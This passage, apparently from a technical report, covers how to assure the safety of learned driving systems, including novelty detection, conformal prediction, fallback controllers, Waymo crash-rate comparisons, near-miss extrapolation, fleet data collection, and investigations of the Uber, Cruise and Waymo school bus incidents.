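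A detector can model the probability of each input directly and flag improbable ones, but Li and colleagues show why a more accurate model can be a worse detector. Suppose familiar measurements cluster around 0 and novel ones around 2, with the same spread. An accurate model of the familiar data assigns −2 the same low probability as 2, so it falsely flags familiar measurements near −2. A model wrongly centred on −10 assigns lower probabilities to larger values throughout this range, which separates the two groups better. Engineers could choose the wrong model deliberately only if they knew where the novel data would be.

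### Features that training discards

A detector can use only the features that the network has learned, and training does not favour features that the task does not require. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance would identify dogs as new. The network could tell cats from trucks without learning features that separate cats from dogs, and its features for the two animals overlapped heavily. The detector scored 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

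According to the National Academies, a detector can fail to flag an unfamiliar input if it differs from the training data along a direction of variation that the network does not represent. If all the vehicles in the training data are roughly the same height, for example, the network may not represent height, and the detector will then treat an unusually tall vehicle as ordinary.

Even when a network has learned features that distinguish novel images from familiar ones, those features may be hard to find among hundreds of irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues used examples of the novel images to select the most useful features, which raised the distance method's score by more than 0.1 on average. But the features that worked best for one set of novel images made detection worse on others.

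Training on broader data helps a model notice unfamiliar situations, because a network that has seen more variety needs more features to represent it. In *SAFe*, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the same network architecture as the basis for a road-hazard detector. One had learned to name the objects in ImageNet photographs, and the other had learned general visual features without labels, by a method called DINOv3. At 95 percent detection, the detector flagged 17.7 percent of normal pixels with the first version and 7.8 percent with the second. But Li and colleagues found that the features of even a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data did not fully separate familiar images from similar novel ones.

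### Unexpected objects on the road

Researchers often test road-hazard detectors on *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), whose anomaly track has 100 real images containing objects outside the detectors' training categories. Laskar and colleagues built a larger test, ISSU, from Indian roads, where the unexpected objects include tyres, animals, piles of sand and deep potholes. Some of its test images come from the same source as its training images, and others from lower-quality dashcam video. Researchers can train a detector on either the Indian images or Cityscapes, a European dataset, to separate the effect of a new region from that of a new camera.

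The table gives the share of normal pixels that three detectors wrongly flagged when they caught 95 percent of the anomalous ones. The figures come from Delić and colleagues, who developed SAFe.

| Test | UNO | PixOOD | SAFe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 2.0% | 54.3% | 4.1% |
| Indian roads, trained on Indian roads | 3.0% | 39.4% | 17.7% |
| Same, with dashcam video | 89.7% | 56.5% | 19.0% |
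| Indian roads, trained on European roads | 92.9% | 73.7% | 16.9% |
| Same, with dashcam video | 92.4% | 80.7% | 20.4% |

UNO has the lowest false-alarm rate on the standard benchmark, but changing either the camera or the region makes it flag almost everything. This is partly because the measure depends on the hardest pixels. Trained on European data, UNO still caught 79 percent of anomalous pixels in the Indian still images at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. To catch 95 percent, it needs a threshold so low that it flags most of the street. SAFe is far more stable, but it still flags a sixth of a normal scene, which is too much for a car that brakes at every alarm. It also takes 7.7 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 107 metres.

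False alarms also become more common in poor visibility, when the driving software most needs warnings. After training on Indian roads, a detector called RbA had a false-alarm rate on the Indian still images of 3 percent in clear daylight and 74 percent at night, at dawn, or in rain or fog. The rate for another detector, Pebal, rose from 4 to 17 percent.

A low false-alarm rate per pixel can also hide poor detection of small objects. If the test images contain one fallen trailer of 95,000 pixels and 50 bricks of 100 pixels each, a detector that finds only the trailer has caught 95 percent of the anomalous pixels. When Laskar and colleagues scored whole objects instead, three detectors had F1 scores of 12 to 22 out of 100 on the smallest objects, compared with 51 to 74 on large ones. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that common tests such as LostAndFound ignore everything beyond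 the road and pavement, so false alarms in trees or buildings do not count.

### Tuning on known novelties

Many detectors train on artificial novelties. *OoDIS* (2024), a benchmark for detecting individual unexpected objects, allows developers to paste objects from unrelated photographs into street scenes. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that detectors trained this way learn to look for unusual textures and may overlook an ordinary traffic cone in the middle of a lane. They created training images by moving objects from the edges of a scene onto its road. Their detector wrongly flagged 2.5 percent of normal pixels on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track, but 11.6 percent on a test with many very small obstacles. Its false alarms included a carriage and distant mountains, neither of which had appeared in training.

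In Laskar and colleagues' results, the benefit of artificial novelties depended heavily on the setting. Adding them reduced RbA's false-alarm rate from 73 to 4 percent when it was trained and tested on similar Indian images, but only from 97 to 81 percent when it was trained on European images.

Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines and gave it a third category, "other", with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network correctly put bottles and cans in "other", since they resemble cups. It did much worse on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A related method trains the network to be unsure about a large set of unrelated images. It improved detection of most new kinds of object but reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar objects in altered images. For a car, that could mean detecting strange objects better but recognising ordinary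 pedestrians less well in poor conditions.

Engineers can estimate how well a detector will recognise new kinds of novelty by training it on some known novelties and testing it on others. The National Academies suggest repeating this with more and more training novelties and extrapolating the trend. The estimate is valid only if the known novelties are a representative sample of future ones. Tyres, cones and animals, for example, may represent other animals well, but not an overturned lorry that has spilled its load.

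### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any classifier and produces a set of labels instead of a single label. The set is mathematically guaranteed to contain the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent. An image that is easy to classify may get one label, and a blurred one may get ten.

Engineers first set aside n labelled examples for calibration. For each, they calculate a score such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so a high score means a bad prediction. If they accept a miss rate of α, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the k-th as a threshold, where:

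k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 999 examples and α = 0.01, k is 990. If the 990th score is 0.95, the prediction set for a new image contains every label whose probability is at least 0.05.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 99 percent chance of being in the first 990, in which case the set contains the correct label. This proof works even for a poor classifier, which produces larger sets. It requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new image with any calibration image would not change the probabilities.

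The guarantee, called coverage, is an average over all images. Suppose a car's camera takes 10,000 images, of which 50 show a person lying in the road. The prediction sets contain the correct label for 9,900 of the other 9,950 images and for none of the 50. Coverage is 99 percent, although the system has missed every person lying in the road. The same can happen with any event that makes up less than 1 percent of the data. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) explains that average coverage weights each class by its frequency, so a shared threshold tends to give rare and difficult classes less coverage than promised.

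### Calibration data for rare cases

Engineers can obtain a coverage guarantee for each class by calibrating each one separately, with its own threshold. The threshold is the k-th score among the class's n calibration examples, so k must not exceed n. For 99 percent coverage, each class therefore needs at least 99 calibration examples that were not used for training.

With only ten examples of people lying in the road, conformal prediction can meet its coverage guarantee only by including that label in every prediction set, even for an empty road. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of predictions for Alzheimer's patients, analyses the alternative of using the largest available score as the threshold. Coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the correct label, is then n/(n + 1) on average for n examples, or 91 percent for ten.

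Even 99 examples give 99 percent coverage only on average over possible calibration sets. In any particular set, the largest score may be too low. If the n examples are independent, the chance that true coverage falls short of 99 percent is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 percent for n = 99. Reducing this chance to 5 percent takes 299 examples, the same number needed to show a 99 percent detection rate by testing.

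| Coverage for one class | Examples needed for the average guarantee | Examples needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 |

Several methods try to reduce the calibration data needed for each class by sharing information between classes. One calibrates similar classes together as a group, but *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) notes that it falls back on the shared threshold for rare classes that it cannot assign to a group. *Predicted Class Correction* learns from other classes how a class's characteristics relate to its threshold, so it can estimate thresholds even for classes without calibration data. It preserves only the average coverage guarantee, so coverage of a rare class depends on how good the estimate is. None of these methods can help with an object whose class is missing from the list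 of labels, because no prediction set can contain that class.

Distribution shift also breaks the guarantee, because new images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. If engineers know how conditions have changed, they can reweight the calibration examples, as in importance sampling. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calibration images show fog, but half of all images in use do. Each foggy image needs a weight of 50 and each clear one about 0.5. The reweighted set is only about as informative as 400 equally weighted images, because the 100 foggy images carry half the total weight. If no calibration image shows fog, reweighting is impossible.

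Engineers can also recalibrate during operation, widening the prediction sets after misses and narrowing them slightly after successes. The National Academies note that this suits predictions of where cars and pedestrians will go, because their actual positions are known a few seconds later. Such a system adapts to steady rain within a drive but cannot adapt to a hazard that appears only once, because the first miss may cause an accident.

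### Handing over to a simpler controller

In the Simplex architecture, engineers pair a learned controller with a simple one whose behaviour they have verified. The learned controller normally runs the system. A monitor regularly checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if it took over, and switches to it before that stops being true. Engineers can design the monitor from the physics of the system, without any failure data, because it does not have to check whether the learned controller is right.

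A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with an emergency brake that slows it by 6 metres per second every second, needs 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 metres, to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels up to another 8 metres before it starts to slow, so the monitor has to hand over to the brake at least 41 metres from the obstacle. If it waits until 30 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 42 kilometres per hour. On a slippery road where the brakes are half as effective, the handover distance rises to about 75 metres, so the guarantee also depends on an assumption about grip.

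The monitor must also detect the obstacle. If it relies on the same camera software as the learned controller, neither will respond to an object that the software misses. A separate radar can help with solid obstacles. For hazards that no simple sensor measures, engineers may have to use a novelty detector as the trigger.

Gu and Easwaran propose a way to detect unfamiliar inputs in systems with a modest number of sensor readings. Their method divides the range of possible readings into boxes and compares how densely the training examples fill each one. When a reading falls in a sparse box, the system rejects the learned component's output and hands control to a conventional controller or a human operator. In their experiments, models made more errors on average in the sparse boxes. Engineers can also use the boxes to see where to collect more data. The method does not suit camera images,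 which have far too many dimensions.

The trigger limits how much safety a fallback can add. If the trigger catches 95 percent of the learned controller's dangerous failures, the system still fails at least 5 percent as often as the controller would alone. Reducing dangerous failures from one in 10,000 hours to one in a billion hours would require the trigger and fallback together to miss at most one failure in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300,000 representative failures without a miss, so the test faces the same shortage of failure data.

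False alarms limit how sensitive the trigger can be. A camera that processes ten images a second and raises one false alarm per million images will interrupt a drive about once every 28 hours. In a fleet of 1,000 cars on the road, that is 36 unnecessary interventions an hour. These interventions can also be dangerous. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights, with the car's perception falsified in about half of them. Phantom objects and missed objects both significantly increased the odds of a collision. The study covers only one kind of intersection, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

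With a graded response, most false alarms would delay a car by a few seconds instead of causing an emergency stop. The National Academies suggest that a car unable to identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, which may allow it to recognise the object. At night it could turn up its headlights. If the object is new and looks capable of moving, the car should leave a wide margin around it.

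### When stopping is unsafe

A fallback also needs a safe state to reach. A factory robot can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying until it can land. Driverless cars typically slow down, pull over if they can, stop and switch on their hazard lights. The standard SAE J3016 calls the intended result a minimal risk condition. This condition lowers the risk of a collision involving the car, but a stationary car can endanger people elsewhere.

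*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects publicly documented cases of driverless cars obstructing traffic by stopping. In Austin, Texas, in 2026, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road near a shooting that left three people dead and 14 in hospital. It obstructed an emergency medical vehicle heading to the scene until first responders steered the car out of the way. San Francisco's transport agency reported in 2023 that robotaxis had repeatedly made unplanned stops in traffic lanes, blocking buses and trams.

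Some cases involved several cars at once. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Cars with the same software are likely to react the same way to the same storm or power cut, and together they can block a road even if one stopped car may be harmless. A safety analysis that considers one car at a time would miss this risk.

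Tandon and colleagues drew their cases from news reports, hearings and other public records, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often stopping causes harm. It also doesn't count the crashes that stopping prevented. The cases do show that developers cannot assume a stopped car is safe wherever it stops.

To choose a better place, the car must understand its surroundings when its perception is most in doubt. Tandon and colleagues recommend that cars learn to recognise emergency scenes and follow gestures and spoken instructions from police and firefighters, with remote human guidance as further support. But remote guidance takes time to arrange, and emergency scenes are rare in training data.

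## Records from deployed fleets

A large fleet regularly encounters situations that a single car may never meet, such as an emergency scene. If a robotaxi service gives half a million rides a week, an event that occurs once in a million rides happens about every two weeks. Waymo reports that its robotaxis drive more than 4 million miles a week, enough to encounter an event that occurs once in 100 million miles about twice a year. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 test cars would take more than four years to encounter one.

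Fleet growth also shortens the wait for statistical evidence. Showing a rate of at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a death. When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated that driving that distance would take about 20 years. At 4 million miles a week, it takes about a year and a half.

A safe fleet accumulates records of its own serious failures much more slowly than an unsafe one. Waymo's published figures imply about one crash with a serious injury per 90 million miles, including crashes that other drivers caused. At that rate, the fleet adds only two or three such records a year.

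### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has compared its driverless cars with human drivers over 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The crash counts come from reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires operators of automated vehicles to file. They include crashes whoever was at fault. The table gives the number of vehicles in each kind of crash per million miles.

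| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 1.06 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have been in about 1,020 over the same distance. They were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over this distance, so the true reduction in serious crashes could be between about 85 and 99 percent.

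The reduction also varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. Using the same method on the first 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types.

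Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, so a fault in the latest one would barely affect the resulting average.

### The choice of human baseline

The human rates come from police reports and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because, according to NHTSA, 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo does not apply this correction to airbag deployments or serious injuries, where the reductions are at least as large.

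In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made their own comparison for 2021 to 2024 and dealt with unreported crashes differently. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers, and their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The judgements are subjective, and the mileage figures still come from Waymo.

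The two studies also use different areas for their human baselines. The table compares their human injury-crash rates per million miles. The middle column excludes Waymo's correction for unreported crashes so that its figures are comparable with those of Teoh and colleagues.

| City | Waymo's baseline | Without the correction | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
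| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The baselines agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ by a factor of 3.6 in San Francisco, partly because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's choice is better in principle, because dense city streets have more crashes per mile, but it makes the result depend heavily on how well the weighting works. With Teoh and colleagues' baselines and the same correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes across these four cities would be about two-thirds, which is smaller than 82 percent but still large.

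Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample, so fewer people were at risk. Using reports from all operators of driverless cars, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28 percent of driverless-car crashes caused an injury, compared with 66 percent of crashes with human drivers. The share was 44 percent for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. They cannot explain the whole reduction in Waymo's crash rate, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes.

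The human baseline also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right baseline for judging whether replacing today's drivers would reduce injuries, but beating it does not show that a car drives as well as an attentive person. Modern safety equipment seems to make little difference to the result. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, injury claims were 92 percent less frequent for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general, and 90 percent less frequent than for drivers of recent models.

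The results apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five cities gets much snow.

### Why the record settles little about deaths

According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US rate of fatal crashes has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's test requires almost exactly that many miles without a death. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 20 percent chance of at most one death over that distance, so a single death would make the record inconclusive.

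However, the national rate is a poor match for city streets. Teoh and colleagues' data contain 4,895 human drivers' involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, with a fatal crash between two cars counted as two involvements. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements over Waymo's distance, and a record with only one would be fairly strong evidence of a lower rate. When the expected number is this small, the choice of baseline can determine whether the record shows a difference. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a separate comparison of deaths and includes them in the category of serious injuries.

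A 95 percent reduction in serious crashes suggests fewer deaths too, but deaths may fall by more or less than 95 percent because driverless cars have a different mix of crashes than human drivers. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was at most 56 percent as large. In the more severe rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the driverless car about eight times as often as the driverless car hit another vehicle.

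Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging about the mistakes that kill people today, but the sample includes only crashes that human drivers had, so the experiment cannot reveal a fatal mistake that only software would make.

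### Near misses as substitute data

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) states that 6.1 million miles with safety drivers were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of low-severity collisions. Near misses are more frequent than minor collisions, so engineers can measure their rate sooner.

Researchers commonly identify near misses by one of two measures. Time-to-collision is the time left before two road users collide if both keep their speed and direction. If a car is 20 metres behind a slower one and closing at 10 metres per second, the time-to-collision is 2 seconds. Post-encroachment time applies to crossing paths and is the time between the first road user leaving the shared area and the second entering it. If a cyclist clears a crossing 0.8 seconds before a car reaches the same spot, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds.

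Each measure overlooks some dangers. A car travelling 5 metres behind another at the same motorway speed has an infinite time-to-collision because the gap is not closing, but it would probably crash if the car ahead braked hard. A low value is also often weak evidence of danger, since a smooth merge at close range can produce the same value as a crash avoided by luck. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) notes that countless encounters with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that researchers disagree on what value between 1 and 2.5 seconds indicates danger.

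### Extrapolating to crashes

Researchers can use extreme value theory to estimate a crash rate from near misses alone. The theory describes how values of a quantity become rarer as they become more extreme. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. In traffic, the extreme values are the encounters with the least time left before a collision, and a crash is an encounter in which that time reaches zero.

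Suppose engineers film a junction and record every post-encroachment time below 1 second. Let y be the amount by which an encounter falls short of that second, so an encounter of 0.8 seconds has y = 0.2 and a crash has y = 1. If the threshold is strict enough, the theory gives the share of near misses that fall short by more than y as approximately:

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how quickly encounters become rarer as they get closer. The shape ξ describes the far end of the distribution. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and when ξ is negative, y has an upper limit. Engineers estimate both numbers from the recorded near misses and then set y to 1.

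The result is very sensitive to the shape. Take a junction with 1,000 near misses a year and σ = 0.2 seconds:

| Shape ξ | Predicted crashes per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 |
| −0.1 | 1.0 |
| −0.2 | 0 |

With 100 recorded near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.09, which is too large to reliably distinguish between these three predictions. More recordings would narrow the range but would not show whether the formula still holds between the closest near miss and a crash. Li, Cao and colleagues therefore describe the assumptions about the tail as strong and hard to verify.

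Researchers can test such a prediction by counting the crashes that follow. Measuring a crash rate to within 20 percent takes 96 crashes, the same as the number of deaths in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. At one crash per junction per year, researchers would have to follow about 20 junctions for five years, and traffic and road layouts may change in that time. Li, Cao and colleagues report that the correlation between near misses and crashes varies with the setting, the threshold and the study design. They conclude that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking the severity of encounters, but not for calculating absolute risk. A fleet operator could reasonably use these measures to decide which of two software versions to examine first, but would need much better evidence to support a death rate extrapolated from them.

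### Near misses and catastrophes with different causes

Like subset simulation, extrapolation assumes that near misses are steps on the way to crashes. But in many near misses, someone noticed the danger and braked or swerved in time. A driver who falls asleep may have no near misses before leaving the road. If the worst crashes happen when nobody reacts, counting successful reactions is little help in estimating how often they happen.

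Learned perception makes this problem worse. A car that calculates time-to-collision from its own detections has no value for a pedestrian it didn't detect. If it passes half a metre from that pedestrian, the log records no near miss. Operators can look for such cases by later running slower, more accurate software on the recordings or by using a roadside sensor, but either may miss the same unusual object.

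Minor crashes can mislead in the same way. Rear-end crashes account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. An operator that reduced its total collisions might mainly be preventing minor rear-end crashes, with no effect on the rare failures that could kill someone.

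Li, Cao and colleagues propose also training on near misses for which a model estimates a high probability of a crash, and on generated variations in which small changes turn a safe outcome into a crash. This would provide many more informative examples, but engineers would first need a reliable estimate of the crash probability, and real crashes are too scarce to check that estimate thoroughly.

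### How fleets select rare moments

A fleet records far more video than engineers can review or label, so they have to choose which moments to save. One method is shadow mode, in which a person drives while driving software plans manoeuvres in the background without carrying them out. The car saves a recording when the software's plan differs too much from what the driver does. Liu and Feng attribute the concept to Tesla, citing a patent application, and note that the literature gives no details.

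Cars can also save a recording when a preset trigger occurs, such as hard braking, an airbag deployment or a disagreement between camera and radar. In a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, a trigger that fires once every 1,000 miles produces 4,000 recordings a week. Engineers have to choose triggers in advance, but if the video was stored, they can search it for a hazard they thought of later, as with Mobileye's text queries in Meteor.

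All three methods produce a biased sample. Suppose cars in shadow mode encounter a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road 1,000 times. The software overlooks 100 of these pedestrians and the human drivers overlook 50, including 30 that the software also overlooks. Shadow mode can save the 70 cases in which only the software failed. The 30 in which both failed are the most dangerous, but the car saves them only if a crash sets off another trigger. A disagreement may also be the driver's mistake, so training the software to copy the driver in every saved case would teach it some of those mistakes.

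Selection also changes how frequent events appear to be. If hard braking occurs in one recording out of three but only once in 1,000 miles of driving, a model trained on the recordings may predict it far too often. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the recordings, as in importance sampling, but weighting can't account for kinds of moments that the fleet never saves.

Also saving a random sample of driving would reveal common situations that the triggers miss. But if this fleet kept one mile in 1,000 at random, it would take about 480 years to capture an event that occurs once in 100 million miles. Engineers therefore depend on choosing the right trigger or query to capture the rarest events.

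### Flight-data monitoring and public reporting

Airlines have long learned from uneventful flights through flight-data monitoring, in which software checks the recordings of routine flights and flags those that exceeded a set limit, for example by approaching too fast or landing too hard. If such events cluster at one airport, the airline can change its procedures or training before an accident. Because the software also checks flights without such events, the airline can calculate how often each event occurs. But the limits reflect hazards that experts already know, so the software can miss unfamiliar ones, as a car's triggers can. Monitoring programmes typically protect the identity of crews, which encourages cooperation but restricts what outsiders can learn.

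Companies must report crashes of automated cars in the US to NHTSA, but not the number of miles the cars drive. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in a form that allows a comparison, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the present system is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion.

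The crash reports take a lot of work to use. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, because companies file updates and several companies may report the same crash. Nearly all the written descriptions were at least partly blacked out, some completely. Until June 2025, companies also had to report any contact, however slight, which filled the database with incidents that a human driver would never report. NHTSA has since introduced damage thresholds. Teoh and colleagues recommend that it also mark one main record for each crash and require monthly mileage for each location, separately for driverless and supervised operation.

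Companies also interpret the form differently. Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver for a driverless car, while Cruise, which ended driverless operation in 2023, entered a remote operator. Jang found that filtering for "none" in the 2021 to 2024 data returned 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Towing is a poor measure of severity. The automated vehicle was the only one towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was towed, probably because operators collect any car that cannot resume driving by itself.

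Jang used a language model to classify the written descriptions, which could replace much of the manual reading. But the companies write these descriptions, and the model's classifications tended to reflect their point of view. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. The descriptions also leave out important facts. In 46 percent of the crashes for which another field named a police agency, the description mentioned no police involvement and the model classified the crash as too minor to report.

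NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes, so near misses and shadow-mode recordings stay with the companies that collect them. Outside researchers have little data beyond the crash reports. The National Academies found few public datasets for safety-critical systems, and only for very few applications. They recommend creating more, each divided into scenarios with an estimate of the potential harm in each. Real recordings of the rarest scenarios would probably have to come from operators of large fleets.

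## Investigations of single accidents and recalls

Crash databases contain only a few lines about each event, while an in-depth investigation of a single accident can establish what a car's software detected from second to second. Recall filings are shorter than investigation reports, but they include the manufacturer's description of the fault and the remedy.

When a learned component fails, investigators can usefully ask whether the situation was missing from the training data, present but poorly learned, or recognised and then mishandled. If it was missing, engineers need to collect or generate examples. If examples were present but had little influence on training, engineers can give them more weight. If the system recognised the danger and still responded wrongly, more examples of it may not help, because the fault is probably in a rule, a priority or a forecast.

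Tandon and colleagues sort their incidents differently, by whether perception, planning or control failed. This shows which part of the software failed but not why, since a perception error can result from missing data or from poor learning. One of their perception failures comes from a statement at a 2024 hearing in California that driverless cars "drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires". Fallen power lines are rare enough that missing data is a plausible explanation.

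### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the road was dry, the street lights were on, and the automated system was driving with a human operator in the driver's seat.

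Fortune (2019), citing the NTSB's findings, reports that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, before she had entered the car's lane, and that the software first classified her as a vehicle. It then switched its classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the software did not identify her as a bicycle moving into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to brake safely.

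A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers 93 metres in 5.6 seconds and 20 metres in 1.2 seconds. With strong braking, at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 23 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes respond. The software therefore had ample time to stop the car when it first detected Herzberg, but too little when it first forecast a collision.

The forecast came late because driving software predicts an object's movement partly from how it classifies the object. For example, a vehicle will probably continue along its lane, while an unidentified object may stay where it is. Streetsblog USA (2019) quotes the NTSB's conclusion that, as the classification changed, the system "was unable to correctly predict the path of the detected object". The NTSB also found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", meaning people who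 cross outside a crosswalk.

People cross away from crosswalks in every city, so Uber's recordings probably contained many examples. The system lacked a design requirement to account for them, and more recordings would have helped little until engineers changed the design. Hand-written assumptions about what can happen on a road can therefore have gaps, as training data can. The human operator was supposed to compensate for such gaps, but the Tempe police concluded that she had been watching a television programme.

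### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then ran over the pedestrian. The robotaxi stopped but soon moved off again, dragging the pedestrian underneath it. Cruise said the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and was trying to pull over.

Pulling over made the injuries worse. The car had incorrectly identified what it had hit and where that person now was, and then followed a procedure suited to a minor side collision. Pulling over is sensible after that kind of collision because a car standing in a traffic lane endangers others. Tandon and colleagues therefore list the case under both perception and control.

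Of the cases in this section, this one most plausibly reflects a gap in the data, because a fleet could drive for a very long time without recording a person trapped under one of its own cars. But engineers do not need such a recording to write a rule that the car must stay stopped after any collision that might involve a person. The drawback of that rule is that some cars will block a lane after harmless bumps.

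The case also shows how much outsiders depend on the operator for information. Tandon and colleagues note that the dragging was initially "not fully disclosed", and they recommend stricter reporting and review of crash footage.

### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign on the side of the bus. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly stopped for such buses but drove on too early. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

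The software has a feature that keeps the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While the car was waiting, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. The feature did not cause this problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions.

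The car had recognised the bus, so this was mainly a case of mishandling. However, if the new prediction method was learned, the wrong forecast could have come from poor training data. The three-way question therefore works better for a single component than for a whole car. A pedestrian detector can work perfectly while the component that predicts the pedestrian's next movement fails for lack of examples.

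Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September and finished installing a fix on 17 November. The updated software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over remaining stopped for a school bus. Waymo counted 12 police citations and no collisions related to the fault.

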